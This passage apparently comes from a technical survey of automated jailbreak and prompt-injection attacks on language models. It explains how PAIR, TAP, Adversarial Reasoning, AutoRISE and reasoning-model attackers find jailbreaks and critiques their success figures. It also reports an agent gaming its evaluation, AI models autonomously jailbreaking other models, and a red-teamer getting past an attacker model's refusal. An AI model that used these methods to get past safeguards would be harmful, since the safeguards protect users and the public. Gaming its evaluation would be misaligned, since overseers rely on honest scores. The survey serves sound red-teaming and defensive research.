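| Qwen3-32B | Fixed harmful prompts | 30.9% (off) | 41.5% (on) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Prompt injection | 54.6% (off) | 66.5% (high) |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Prompt injection | 19.4% (low) | 17.6% (high) |

Reasoning made the Qwen models less safe, while more reasoning effort made GPT-5.6-Terra slightly safer. Differences in safety training could explain this, since a model may need to learn how to use its reasoning for safety, as in TARS. But the comparisons aren't equivalent, because the Qwen tests compare reasoning with no reasoning, while the GPT-5.6-Terra test compares a little reasoning with a lot. For Qwen3.5-9B, almost all of the loss in safety came from switching reasoning on, and going from medium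 to high effort made no real difference.

For GPT-5.6-Terra, the number of attempts affected the success rate much more than the amount of reasoning did. With ten attempts instead of one, the rate rose from 19.4% to 48.4% at low reasoning effort and from 17.6% to 43.6% at high effort.

*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) found a larger benefit when the researchers replayed stored attacks on GPT-5.4-mini at medium effort. Success rates dropped substantially, though not to zero. But the researchers had not developed these attacks against that setting, and a new search might have found more effective prompts.

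### Live searches against reasoning targets

Cao and colleagues ran both stored and live attacks on the same models, and their results show how much the choice between the two can matter. They used supervised fine-tuning to train one version of Llama 3.1 8B to draft and check its answers, and reinforcement learning to train another. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT questions, as judged by Llama Guard.

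| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Stored PAIR prompts | Live PAIR | Live TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% | 73.8% | 57.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.2% | 30.4% | 15.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

Live PAIR did only a little better than the stored prompts on the original model, but it succeeded three times as often as they did on the supervised version. Testing with stored prompts alone would have overstated the effect of the training, because their success rate fell to less than a sixth of its original level, while live PAIR's fell only to about two-fifths, even though the training data included thousands of PAIR prompts.

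The choice of judge also made a large difference. With HarmBench's classifier as the judge, live PAIR succeeded on 9.9% of questions against the supervised version instead of 30.4%, still more than twice the stored prompts' 3.8%. This second judge is also a useful check on the version trained by reinforcement learning, because Llama Guard had supplied part of that version's reward. Live PAIR's success rate against that version was only 0.3% under HarmBench's classifier, so its robustness doesn't seem to depend on having learned to score well with Llama Guard.

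These are small models trained specifically to resist jailbreaks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also tested a leading commercial model, GPT-5, using TAP to write instructions that an AI agent would encounter during a task. The attack succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B but less than 5% on GPT-5. The two models differ greatly in size and training, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning.

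GPT-5 was also more widely vulnerable than its low average suggests. One version of the attack optimised each injection for a single task, and the other searched for injections that would work across many. Their average success rates on GPT-5 were 4.5% and 4.7%, but the second compromised 30.0% of the pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, about twice as many as the first. However, it never succeeded on a set of travel tasks that the search had not used.

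TAP's success rate was also in single digits in Franco's tests on Claude Opus 4.8. The study of about 600 attacker-target pairs by Panfilov and colleagues includes closed reasoning models. A stronger adaptive attack may still succeed. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained a separate attacker against each of five open reasoning models. These attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time on models without added defences.

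They also compared two defences against prompt injection. Output-level training teaches a model to give the same response whether or not a prompt contains an injection, while activation-level training teaches it to keep its internal states the same. On one set of fixed attacks against GPT-OSS-20B, the attack success rate was 4.4% with output-level training and 29.6% with activation-level training. On a different benchmark, with attackers trained on the defended models, the rates were 57.4% and 37.0%. A developer who had tested only the fixed attacks would probably have chosen output-level training, even though it did worse against attackers that could adapt.

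## Giving the attacker more computation: Adversarial Reasoning and AutoRISE

Letting a target reason for longer can make some attacks fail more often, but an attacker can use more computation too. In each round, PAIR's attacker writes only a short assessment and one new prompt. Adversarial Reasoning, from February 2025, compares many candidate prompts for the same goal and learns from the differences. AutoRISE, from April 2026, has a coding agent rewrite the attack procedure itself.

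### Jailbreaking as a search problem

A reasoning model can often do better on a maths problem by producing many candidate solutions and keeping the best one, but only if there is a way to tell good candidates from bad ones. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), a paper on programming problems, starts from the observation that extra computation isn't enough when the selection signal is weak. For example, if a checker accepts every candidate, producing more doesn't improve the choice.

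Finding a jailbreak has a similar structure, with prompts as the candidates and the judge as the checker. But the attacker usually has to send a prompt to the target to find out whether it works. More computation for the attacker therefore tends to mean more queries, and it can be hard to tell which of the two helped.

*AutoDAN-Reasoning* (Liu and Xiao, 2025) extended AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds a library of strategies from its past attempts. The attacker model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote up to eight prompts per round instead of one, and the attack kept the prompt that drew the highest-scoring response. On 400 HarmBench behaviours, the success rate against the reasoning model o4-mini rose from 21.2% with one candidate to 24.9% with four and 26.1% with eight. A beam search, which tries combinations of strategies and keeps the best eight at each step, reached 33.7%.

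The beam search also used far more queries. As published, its second step pairs each of eight strategies with every other strategy in a pool of at least nine, which produces at least 64 prompts, while the simpler method sends eight. The result therefore doesn't show that combining strategies works better than using the same number of queries on separate prompts.

### How Adversarial Reasoning works

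PAIR's judge returns only a pass or a fail. After twenty failures, the attacker can read the refusals but has no measure of which prompt came closest to succeeding. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik et al., 2025) replaces the pass/fail result with a score that varies even when every attempt fails. Designers of both PAIR and TAP worked on the paper.

For each goal, they chose a short opening $y = (y_1, \dots, y_l)$ that the target might use if it were complying. The loss of a prompt $P$ measures how unlikely the target is to begin its answer with those words:

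$$L(P, y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{l} \log p_T(y_i \mid P, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

In the paper's example, two prompts for the same goal have losses of 3.7 and 5.9. By the formula, the target has about a 2.5% chance of starting its response with the chosen words after the first prompt and a 0.3% chance after the second. A pass-or-fail judge would probably reject both responses, but the loss shows that the first prompt makes the compliant opening about nine times as likely.

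GCG minimises the same kind of loss by swapping tokens. Adversarial Reasoning uses no gradients and keeps its prompts in ordinary language. It also doesn't edit the prompts directly. It edits the instructions from which the attacker writes them, which the paper calls the reasoning string. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. The program picks the most promising instructions found so far.
2. The attacker writes 16 prompts from them, and the program computes the loss of each.
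3. A feedback model receives some of these prompts, sorted by loss, and explains in words why the better ones might be working. It does this eight times with different samples.
4. A refiner model rewrites the instructions to take account of each explanation, which gives eight new versions.
5. The program scores each new version by the lowest loss among the prompts it leads to, and adds it to a list of the best 32.

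The score uses the lowest loss because one working prompt is enough. The list lets the search go back to earlier instructions if the new ones are no better. The refiner rewrites the instructions because appending every explanation would have made them long and contradictory.

The search runs for 15 iterations and sends the target up to 240 prompts per goal. Computing losses takes about 1,900 more passes through the target. The same model serves as attacker, feedback model and refiner.

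### Targets that hide their probabilities

Computing the loss requires the probability that the target assigns to each token, which is more than black-box access provides. Anyone who runs an open model can read these probabilities. The researchers couldn't get all of them for Llama 3.1 405B, even though it is an open model, because it was too large to run on their own machines and the hosting service didn't supply them.

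For such targets, Sabbaghi and colleagues instead ran the search on three small open models, two of which had extra training against jailbreaks, and averaged the loss over them. They then sent every prompt from the search to the real target and counted the attack as a success if any prompt worked.

That search did not use the real target's answers, so this is a static attack with a very large set of prompts. Because the stand-ins were ordinary chat models, the attack also avoids the problem GCG had with TARS, which answered only after a long chain of thought.

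### Results against PAIR and TAP

The tests used 50 HarmBench behaviours, so each behaviour accounts for two percentage points. Three experts checked every success that the HarmBench judge reported, without knowing which method had produced it, and a success counted only if all three agreed. Mixtral was the attacker throughout.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | Adversarial Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34% | 48% | 60% |
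| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B with extra safety training | 22% | 32% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B with extra safety training | 32% | 40% | 70% |
| GPT-4o (through stand-ins) | 62% | 88% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (through stand-ins) | 46% | 50% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (through stand-ins) | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| o1-preview (through stand-ins) | 16% | 20% | 56% |

Adversarial Reasoning did better than PAIR on every model and better than TAP on all but GPT-4o. On the open models, it used an average of 48 queries per success, compared with 33 for PAIR and 20 for TAP. Its average was higher partly because it kept finding jailbreaks for longer. When the team extended PAIR to 15 rounds against Llama-2-7B, only 11% of its successes came after the third round, compared with 37% for Adversarial Reasoning. PAIR's attacker again tended to drift off topic, this time after a few refusals.

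The result on o1-preview is the most striking, but it depends heavily on the number of tries. Sending only one prompt per goal succeeded 10% to 14% of the time, depending on the stand-in, which is below PAIR's 16%. Sending all the prompts from a search on a single stand-in raised the range to between 6% and 30%. Only the search that used the three-model average reached 56%.

PAIR's recommended limit is 90 queries, well under 240, and the team also repeated queries up to three times when o1-preview's content filter blocked them. Without a control that sends o1-preview 240 unoptimised prompts, it isn't clear how much of the 40-point lead over PAIR comes from the search and how much from the extra tries. Random variation also affects the results. With Llama-2 as the stand-in, sending all the prompts did worse than sending one (6% against 10%), which can only be luck or a difference between runs.

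The attack succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, the other reasoning target, on every behaviour. Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute this to R1's weak safeguards rather than to reasoning.

### Better feedback or a better attacker?

The team also changed the attacker, with Llama-3-8B as the target:

| Attacker | PAIR | TAP | Adversarial Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B (weaker) | 20% | 18% | 64% |
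| Mixtral 8x7B (stronger) | 66% | 76% | 88% |

Adversarial Reasoning with Vicuna as the attacker did nearly as well as PAIR with Mixtral. Extra computation and a better signal made up for most of the difference between the two models.

The reverse experiment replaced Mixtral with DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger attacker, in PAIR. The success rate stayed at 16% on o1-preview and fell from 20% to 16% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sabbaghi and colleagues conclude that feedback based on the loss is necessary to jailbreak stronger models. This goes further than the evidence, which shows only that one reasoning model did no better than Mixtral in PAIR's loop, using instructions written for older chat models. A reasoning model with more freedom might do better.

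The team tested the feedback more directly on ten goals for which the method had succeeded after more than one iteration. They ran the search again, but gave the feedback model the prompts in the wrong order, so that it explained the wrong differences. The search still succeeded on five goals with the order reversed, and on four with the order shuffled. This suggests that the feedback helped. But the comparison probably exaggerates the drop, because all ten goals were past successes, and a second run in the correct order might also have failed on some of them.

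The loss is also only a rough guide to whether a prompt will work. On the version of Llama-3-8B with extra safety training, it stayed high even for successful prompts, although these had lower losses on average than failed ones. Some jailbroken responses began with a refusal and then complied, which a loss based on the opening words can't capture.

A graded score isn't automatically better than pass or fail. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced TAP's ten-point scale with a yes or no, the attack worked just as well. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a possible explanation in *Reject, Remember, Retry*. Their judge rated each response in a multi-turn attack from 0 to 100 for risk. On HarmBench, moving out of the lowest band (0 to 20) made later success two to five times as likely, but further increases added little. In most of their tests, conversations in the top band that hadn't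 yet succeeded were less likely than average to succeed later. The score indicated whether a target had started to engage, but not how close the attack was to working.

The loss comes from the target's probabilities instead of a judge's score, which may be why it gave the search more useful information. No experiment here compares the two kinds of graded score in the same attack.

### AutoRISE: searching over attack programs

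Adversarial Reasoning changes the attacker's instructions within a loop that people designed. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) of Microsoft let a coding agent change the loop itself. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, edits a single Python file that contains the whole attack: the prompt templates, the mix of techniques, and the rules for choosing targets and types of harm. The file starts with nine known techniques.

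A separate program, which the agent can't edit, runs each version of the attack for five minutes and gives it the score

$$S = 0.6\,r + 0.1\,(d + n + c + t).$$

Here $r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $d$ measures how much the prompts differ from one another, and $n$ is the share of prompts unlike those of the last three cycles. The last two terms reward coverage, where $c$ is the share of the eight harm categories with at least three successes and $t$ is the share of targets with at least one. The edit stays if the score rises, and otherwise the file goes back to its previous version.

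The agent also receives success rates for each technique and target, sample responses and the judges' reasons. It writes a hypothesis about why the last edit helped or hurt and keeps its notes from one cycle to the next.

It is important that the agent can't change how it is scored, because editing the test would be an easy way to raise its score. *Claudini* (2026) applied a similar approach to attacks that use a model's weights. Its agents mostly recombined known methods and did much worse without a library of them. In one run, the agent began gaming the evaluation.

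Three models from different companies judge each response, and at least two must agree that it is harmful. Gautam and colleagues first used the StrongREJECT rubric, but it often counted a response as harmful just for engaging with the topic. On 1,100 responses labelled by people, only 66.5% of those it flagged were harmful. With that precision, the agent would have spent its time learning to produce false positives. A new rubric raised the precision to 91.3%.

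To see whether editing code helped, they ran three versions of the agent for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1:

| What the agent could change | Average success rate, cycles 18 to 30 | Best cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% | 55% |
| Settings and new prompt templates | 64% | 83% |
| Anything in the file | 79% | 85% |

The unrestricted agent averaged 15 points higher than the agent limited to templates, but its best cycle was only two points better, so its advantage was in staying at a high level. New templates soon stopped producing prompts that counted as novel, while the unrestricted agent could write functions that combined several techniques and could choose between them by category. The experiment covers one fairly easy target, apparently with a single run of each version.

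### Where the 17-point gain comes from

The main results come from two runs of the agent. The Standard run attacked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3 for 36 cycles. The Frontier run attacked GPT-5.4 and o4-mini for 150 cycles. Gautam and colleagues kept 200 successful prompts from each run and sent them to 11 models. For comparison, they sent the same models prompts from seven published datasets and from AutoDAN-Turbo, without adapting any of them to the target.

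Neither run had attacked five of the 11 models. On those five, the Standard prompts succeeded 40.0% of the time on average, 17 points more than the strongest comparison, a dataset called JBDistill-Bench (23.0%). The average hides large differences, as the first five rows show:

| Target | Best comparison set | Standard prompts | Frontier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.0% | 88.0% | 43.5% |
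| Phi-4-mini | 41.6% | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.6% | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | 28.6% | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.4% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (attacked in Frontier run) | 1.4% | 3.0% | 12.2% |
| o4-mini (attacked in Frontier run) | 11.0% | 3.0% | 26.8% |

GPT-4.1-mini accounts for 60% of the total gain over JBDistill-Bench. The Standard run had attacked GPT-4.1, a larger model from the same family. The average gain on the other four models is 8.5 points. On Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4, at least one existing dataset did better than the Standard prompts.

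The comparison also favours AutoRISE in two ways. Several of the datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, consist mainly of plain harmful requests, which aren't meant to get past a model's defences. And every AutoRISE prompt had already worked at least once on a recent model. Running PAIR or TAP live on the same targets would have been a harder test.

On the three hardest targets, the Frontier prompts did much better than anything else, but the agent had practised on two of those models. The fairest result is on GPT-5.2, which it had not practised on. There the success rate rose sixfold, but only from 1.4% to 8.5%.

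Even the recorded successes were unreliable. When the team resent prompts to the frontier targets, the prompts worked about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. Many of the jailbreaks in the collection therefore succeeded partly by luck, and a best-of-N measure counts such lucky results as successes.

The two runs ended with very different attacks. In the Standard run, three of the nine starting techniques produced 90% of the jailbreaks. In the Frontier run, the starting techniques stalled at a 1% to 2% success rate, so the agent switched to two others, one based on encoding the request and one on filling the prompt with examples. These produced 97% of the run's jailbreaks. Both come from known families of attack, so the agent mainly contributed by finding which attacks worked on which model.

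The Frontier prompts also transferred more evenly, with success rates between 40% and 45% on four of the five unseen models. Gautam and colleagues think well-defended targets forced the agent to look for weaknesses that many models share. The transfer results for PAIR and Rainbow Teaming fit this explanation. But the Frontier run was also four times as long, so the targets may not be the only reason.

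### What each method searches, and what it costs

| | PAIR | Adversarial Reasoning | AutoRISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | A prompt | Instructions for writing prompts | A program that writes prompts |
| Feedback | Pass or fail, and the response | Loss on a compliant opening | A combined score, with detailed results |
| Access needed | Black-box | Token probabilities of the target or a stand-in | Black-box |
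| Result | A jailbreak for one goal | A jailbreak for one goal | A reusable attack program |
| Cost | Up to 90 queries per goal | Up to 240 queries per goal, plus about 1,900 loss calculations | $116 for both runs |

Adversarial Reasoning starts from scratch for each goal, so 50 goals can take 12,000 queries and nearly 100,000 loss calculations. AutoRISE's two runs together took about 15 hours, and judging was the largest expense. The Standard run recorded 579 jailbreaks for $41, or about 7 cents each, while the Frontier run recorded 258 for $75, or about 29 cents each. Testing another model with the finished prompts costs $1 to $3.

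These prices aren't directly comparable with the cost of attacks that pursue a fixed goal, because AutoRISE, like Rainbow Teaming, chooses its own requests within each category of harm.

Nobody seems to have compared the three methods on the same goals with equal budgets, and such comparisons can change the ranking. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks under the same limits on turns, retries and strategies, and some lost much of their advantage. How an attack wrote its prompts explained most of the remaining differences, while revising failed prompts gave only moderate gains. Sampling repeatedly from one fixed strategy could do about as well as more elaborate ways of generating variety.

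### How much of the gain comes from memory?

All of these attackers use information from failed attempts. PAIR keeps a history of its attempts, Adversarial Reasoning revises its instructions, and AutoRISE's agent keeps notes. An attacker that uses more computation usually accumulates more of this information, so part of its advantage could come from memory.

*Reject, Remember, Retry* tests this in a multi-turn attack. If a turn fails to raise the judge's risk score, the attacker deletes that exchange and tries something else. It can do this because users of a model's API send the whole conversation with each request. Later requests therefore leave out the target's refusal, but the attacker keeps a short summary of what it tried and why it failed.

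Novikova and colleagues removed parts of this design and measured how often at least one of five runs succeeded, with up to 20 queries per run:

| Version | Success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 51.1% | 6,092 |
| Deletes failed turns; gets the judge's explanation instead of a summary | 48.3% | 6,277 |
| Deletes failed turns and forgets them | 36.1% | 7,570 |
| Keeps the summary but never deletes failed turns | 35.6% | 6,201 |

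Removing the failed turns from the attacker's memory lowered the score by 15 points, and giving it the judge's explanations recovered 12 of them. Information about why an attempt failed seems to matter much more than how the attacker stores it. But the attacker also had to hide the refusal from the target. The version in the last row kept its summary and still did no better than the one with no memory of the failed turns.

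PAIR already does both, since its target never sees the attacker's history. This kind of memory therefore improves most on other multi-turn attacks, where attacker and target usually share one conversation. On HarmBench, with GPT-4o as the target, the full method succeeded 42.2% of the time with Mistral Large as the attacker and 36.7% with Mistral Small. The best competing method reached 15.6% with Mistral Large.

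The 15-point difference is less certain than it looks. The averages give equal weight to HarmBench and a second benchmark that appears, from the reported percentages, to have only 15 tasks. One task in that second benchmark therefore moves the average by more than three points. The same judge was also used both to guide the attack and to count its successes. None of the six targets was a reasoning model.

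The attack was also an inefficient search. It rejected about half of its own turns, and only 15% to 21% of rejections led directly to an accepted turn. Because each turn had to beat the best score so far, a conversation that reached the top band without succeeding had almost no room to improve. Such conversations later succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those that peaked between 40 and 60. Novikova and colleagues describe the process as limited rejection sampling with memory. They suggest that providers could keep their own record of refused exchanges, so that deleting a refusal from the conversation would no longer hide it.

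Neither of the larger methods has had an equivalent test. The shuffled-feedback experiment comes closest for Adversarial Reasoning, because it corrupted the feedback but left the search intact. In AutoRISE, all three versions of the agent kept notes, so comparing them can't show what the notes contributed.

An attacker can also keep its memory from one goal to the next. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoAttack, which stores techniques and how often each has worked. It retires techniques that stop working and occasionally tries them again. On 150 AdvBench goals, it succeeded 95.3% of the time against Kimi K2.5 and 96.7% against MiniMax M2.1. TAP, with the same limit of 80 attempts per goal, succeeded 54.7% and 57.3% of the time.

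A longer run of MemoAttack on Qwen3.5 gives more direct evidence that memory helps than the comparison with TAP, which differs from MemoAttack in other ways too. The run covered 400 goals in random order. As the store of techniques grew, the average number of attempts per goal over the latest 50 goals fell from 19.7 to 10.9. PAIR and TAP begin every goal with an empty history, so a test that uses them may overestimate how many attempts a persistent attacker would need.

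## Off-the-shelf reasoning models as attackers: the Hagendorff study

In Adversarial Reasoning and AutoRISE, the attacker works inside a program that scores and selects its attempts. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, tested a much simpler setup. They gave a reasoning model written instructions and a harmful goal, connected it to a target and let the two models talk. They reported an overall success rate of 97.14%. The revised version, published under the same title in *Nature Communications* (2026), adds a non-reasoning attacker for comparison and a test of a defence.

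### One conversation of ten turns

The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The nine targets included ordinary chat models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and models that can reason, such as o4-mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both an attacker and a target.

Hagendorff and colleagues used Grok 3 to generate 70 harmful requests, ten in each of seven categories, and checked them by hand. They avoided AdvBench because they found many redundant or nonsensical items in it. The attacker received one request as its goal and had ten turns to work towards it. Every attacker tried every item once on every target, which makes

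$$4 \times 9 \times 70 = 2{,}520$$

conversations and 25,200 responses.

PAIR sends each prompt to the target in a new conversation, but in the Hagendorff study the target kept the whole exchange in context, so the attacker could open with harmless questions and escalate gradually. In principle, the target could also notice where the questions were leading. The attacker planned in its chain of thought, which the target never saw. No judge guided the attacker during the conversation, so it had to gauge its progress from the target's replies.

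Three judges (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) scored every response from 0 to 5, where 5 meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. The researchers averaged the three scores.

### What the 97.14% means

The success rate is the number of items that reached the maximum score at least once, divided by the total number of items:

$$\frac{68}{70} = 97.14\%.$$

Each item had 36 attacker-target pairings, with ten responses per pairing. An item counted as a success if at least one of those 360 responses scored 5.

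This is best-of-N counting, except that the attempts come from different attackers and targets. If each of the 36 conversations had an independent 9.4% chance of success, the expected result would be

$$1-(1-0.094)^{36} \approx 97\%.$$

9.4% isn't an estimate of the true rate, because the real conversations weren't independent and some pairings worked much better than others. But 97.14% is possible even if most attempts failed.

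An appendix to the preprint helps show how often a single conversation worked. It compares two scoring scales on the responses in Gemini 2.5 Flash's conversations, apparently the 6,300 responses that Gemini elicited as an attacker. Only 3.1% of them, about 195, scored the maximum of 5. Even if each came from a different conversation, at most about 195 of Gemini's 630 conversations, or 31%, reached the maximum. Gemini's reported success rate as an attacker is 71.43%.

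On the second scale, a more lenient one from another paper, 5.7% of the same responses got the top score. Such differences are common. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) found six approaches to defining harm across 76 red-teaming studies, and some studies combined several. For this reason, Hagendorff and colleagues decline to compare their success rate with those in other studies.

The study's strict threshold also makes the attacks look weaker in one respect, because it counts a conversation that falls just short of 5 as a failure. The highest score in each DeepSeek-R1 conversation averaged 4.02, so many conversations that never reached 5 probably still produced something harmful. However, the headline figure gives each item 36 chances to reach 5.

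### Results by attacker and by target

The rates for individual models pool attempts in the same way. An attacker's rate is the share of the 70 items on which it got a 5 from at least one of the nine targets:

| Attacker | Items with a top score | Mean score per response | Refusals by targets, out of 6,300 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% | 2.19 | 1,014 |
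| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% | 0.55 | 2,003 |

A target's rate is the share of items on which at least one of the four attackers got a 5 from it. The text of the study gives this figure for seven of the nine targets:

| Target | Items with a top score | Number out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | 50 |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.43% | 50 |
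| GPT-4o | 61.43% | 43 |
| o4-mini | 34.29% | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% | 23 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% | 2 |

These figures cannot be shares of conversations. If they were, the average over the four attackers would equal the average over the nine targets, because both would cover the same 2,520 conversations. The attackers average 65.4%, but the targets would average only 62.7% even if the two missing ones had failed on every item.

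Resistance varied widely between targets. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a response with the top harm score on only two items, although four attackers each had ten turns to get one. It refused in about half of its responses, compared with 4.18% for DeepSeek-V3. Safety training is a more likely cause of these differences than the ability to reason, though the experiment can't isolate its effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on twice as many items as o4-mini, even though both can reason.

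To test whether the conversations mattered, the researchers also sent each request directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 did worst on this test, but it gave a top-scoring answer to only three of the 70 requests, compared with 63 in conversation. Some of that difference comes from the number of tries, because DeepSeek-V3 gave one response per item in the direct test and forty in conversation. But repeating the same direct request forty times would probably have added little, since the models ran at temperature 0 and would have given much the same answer each time. A better control would send forty differently worded requests without any plan connecting them.

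### What the attackers did after a success

DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped asking for harmful information once it had some. In some conversations it recognised that the jailbreak had worked, cited ethical or safety concerns and stopped the attack. In others it began to summarise the target's answers instead of asking new questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and asked nothing more. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail and practical applications, and its scores stayed high or rose until the end.

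This affects the mean scores in the attacker table. Grok 3 Mini has a higher mean than DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 reached the maximum on more items. The mean partly measures persistence, because it covers all ten turns and falls when an attacker succeeds early and then changes the subject.

Stopping early may also have prevented some attackers from getting the top score. One more question might have drawn out an answer scoring 5 instead of 4, and Hagendorff and colleagues think early withdrawal often kept Gemini's scores below the maximum.

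Qwen3 235B mostly failed, for two reasons. It often revealed its planned questions or persuasion tactics to the target, despite instructions to keep them private. It also confused its role and began trying to prevent a jailbreak. Its result of 12.86% therefore mainly reflects Qwen3's weakness as an attacker. A developer who tested a model with Qwen3 alone could have concluded that the model was safe.

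### How far the judges agreed

The three judges largely agreed about which responses were worse than others. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters' scores match perfectly, averaged 0.883. They agreed less about exact scores, which Cohen's kappa measures:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses to which two judges give the same score, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa averaged 0.516, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa is the more relevant of the two statistics because the success rate depends on responses scoring exactly 5.

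The researchers also scored 100 random responses themselves, and their average scores correlated strongly with the judges' (0.925). This supports the mean scores more than the headline figure of 97.14%. Between 2.31% and 7.89% of responses scored 5, depending on the category of harm, so a random sample of 100 would contain only about two to eight of them. A sample drawn from the top-scoring responses would have tested the headline figure more directly.

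Two of the three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, so they scored some of their own answers. Averaging over the three judges limits the effect of any bias this caused. Hagendorff and colleagues checked by hand whether some of the harmful instructions would work, but they left most unchecked and acknowledge that these may contain invented details.

### How autonomous were the attackers?

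The attackers were autonomous in the sense that nobody intervened once a conversation had begun, which is also true of PAIR's attacker. Hagendorff and colleagues make the stronger claim that reasoning models no longer need the complex instructions and other support that earlier attacks relied on.

The researchers gave the attacking models detailed instructions, refined through extensive pretesting. The instructions listed eight persuasion strategies, recommended a gradual approach and explained how to handle refusals. The journal version reports that attackers given only a brief order to jailbreak the target didn't appear able to succeed.

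To see which strategies the attackers used, the researchers sorted their messages into ten categories with the help of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One message could belong to several:

| Category | Share of attacker messages |
|---|---|
| Flattery or building rapport | 84.75% |
| Educational or research framing | 68.56% |
| Hypothetical framing | 65.67% |
| Technical jargon | 44.42% |

The attackers' instructions included the first three strategies but not technical jargon, so its use is the clearest sign of the attackers adding something of their own. Overall, Hagendorff and colleagues found little creativity beyond what the instructions suggested. They distinguish their method from GOAT, an earlier multi-turn attack, partly because GOAT's instructions fix the strategies in advance, but that difference seems smaller than they make it sound.

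A person had to write the instructions, but the attackers chose among the listed strategies, fitted them to the goal and adapted to each reply on their own. This still matters for security, because one set of instructions worked for 70 goals and nine targets without further human effort.

### Does the attacker need to reason?

The preprint tested only reasoning models as attackers, so it couldn't show that reasoning made them effective. The journal version adds DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, with the same instructions. The researchers chose it because its weak safety training made it unlikely to refuse the attacker role. On a random subset of items, it drew 900 responses, and four of them scored 5. The mean score was 0.885. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate.

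DeepSeek-V3 clearly did badly. Four of its responses scored 5, whereas about 28 would have at Gemini's rate of 3.1%. But "essential" is too strong, because the control covers only one non-reasoning model. Qwen3 235B, which does reason, had a lower mean score of 0.55 on the full set of items, so reasoning was evidently not sufficient.

DeepSeek-V3 may also have been unable to plan privately, since a chat model in this setup sends everything it writes to the target. PAIR's attacker, by contrast, writes an assessment that never reaches the target. Letting DeepSeek-V3 write similar private notes would help separate the benefits of reasoning training from those of private planning.

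*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this test. Its attackers wrote a plan that the target didn't see, held a short conversation with the target, and then reviewed what had gone wrong. They could repeat this cycle up to ten times for each strategy, with access to their earlier failures. On 200 HarmBench behaviours, the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-4o.

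That figure is close to Hagendorff's 97.14%, but it is a much stronger result because it comes from one attacker and one target. In the Hagendorff study, four attackers together got a top score from GPT-4o on only 61.43% of items. But the message limits were very different. Kritz and colleagues let each attacker try its own strategy and then eight written by human red-teamers. Each strategy could run for ten cycles of six messages, which allows up to 540 messages per goal. The two studies' judges also used different standards.

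Non-reasoning attackers did well under these conditions. Scale AI's summary of earlier results from the project, *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, gives success rates against GPT-4o of 93% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 91% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 98% for human experts. However, Kritz and colleagues found that reasoning models learned faster from failed attempts and depended less on the human strategies. Their reasoning models were mostly newer, which could explain part of the advantage.

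*Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) is further evidence that an attack can work without a reasoning attacker. It used Gemma 3 27B, an ordinary chat model, to compare attack methods, first with equal numbers of attacker queries and then with equal numbers of tokens. Sampling many attacks in parallel was more effective than refining a few over several rounds, as long as the attacker followed instructions well.

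These results suggest that reasoning helps an attacker that has to manage a whole conversation with little support. A chat model can do much the same job if it has private planning, repeated attempts and good strategies.

### Attackers that refuse to attack

Safety training also affects the attacker. Kritz and colleagues found that most capable commercial models refuse to help jailbreak another model. An experienced red-teamer overcame this refusal in one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same approach then worked on nearly every other model they tried.

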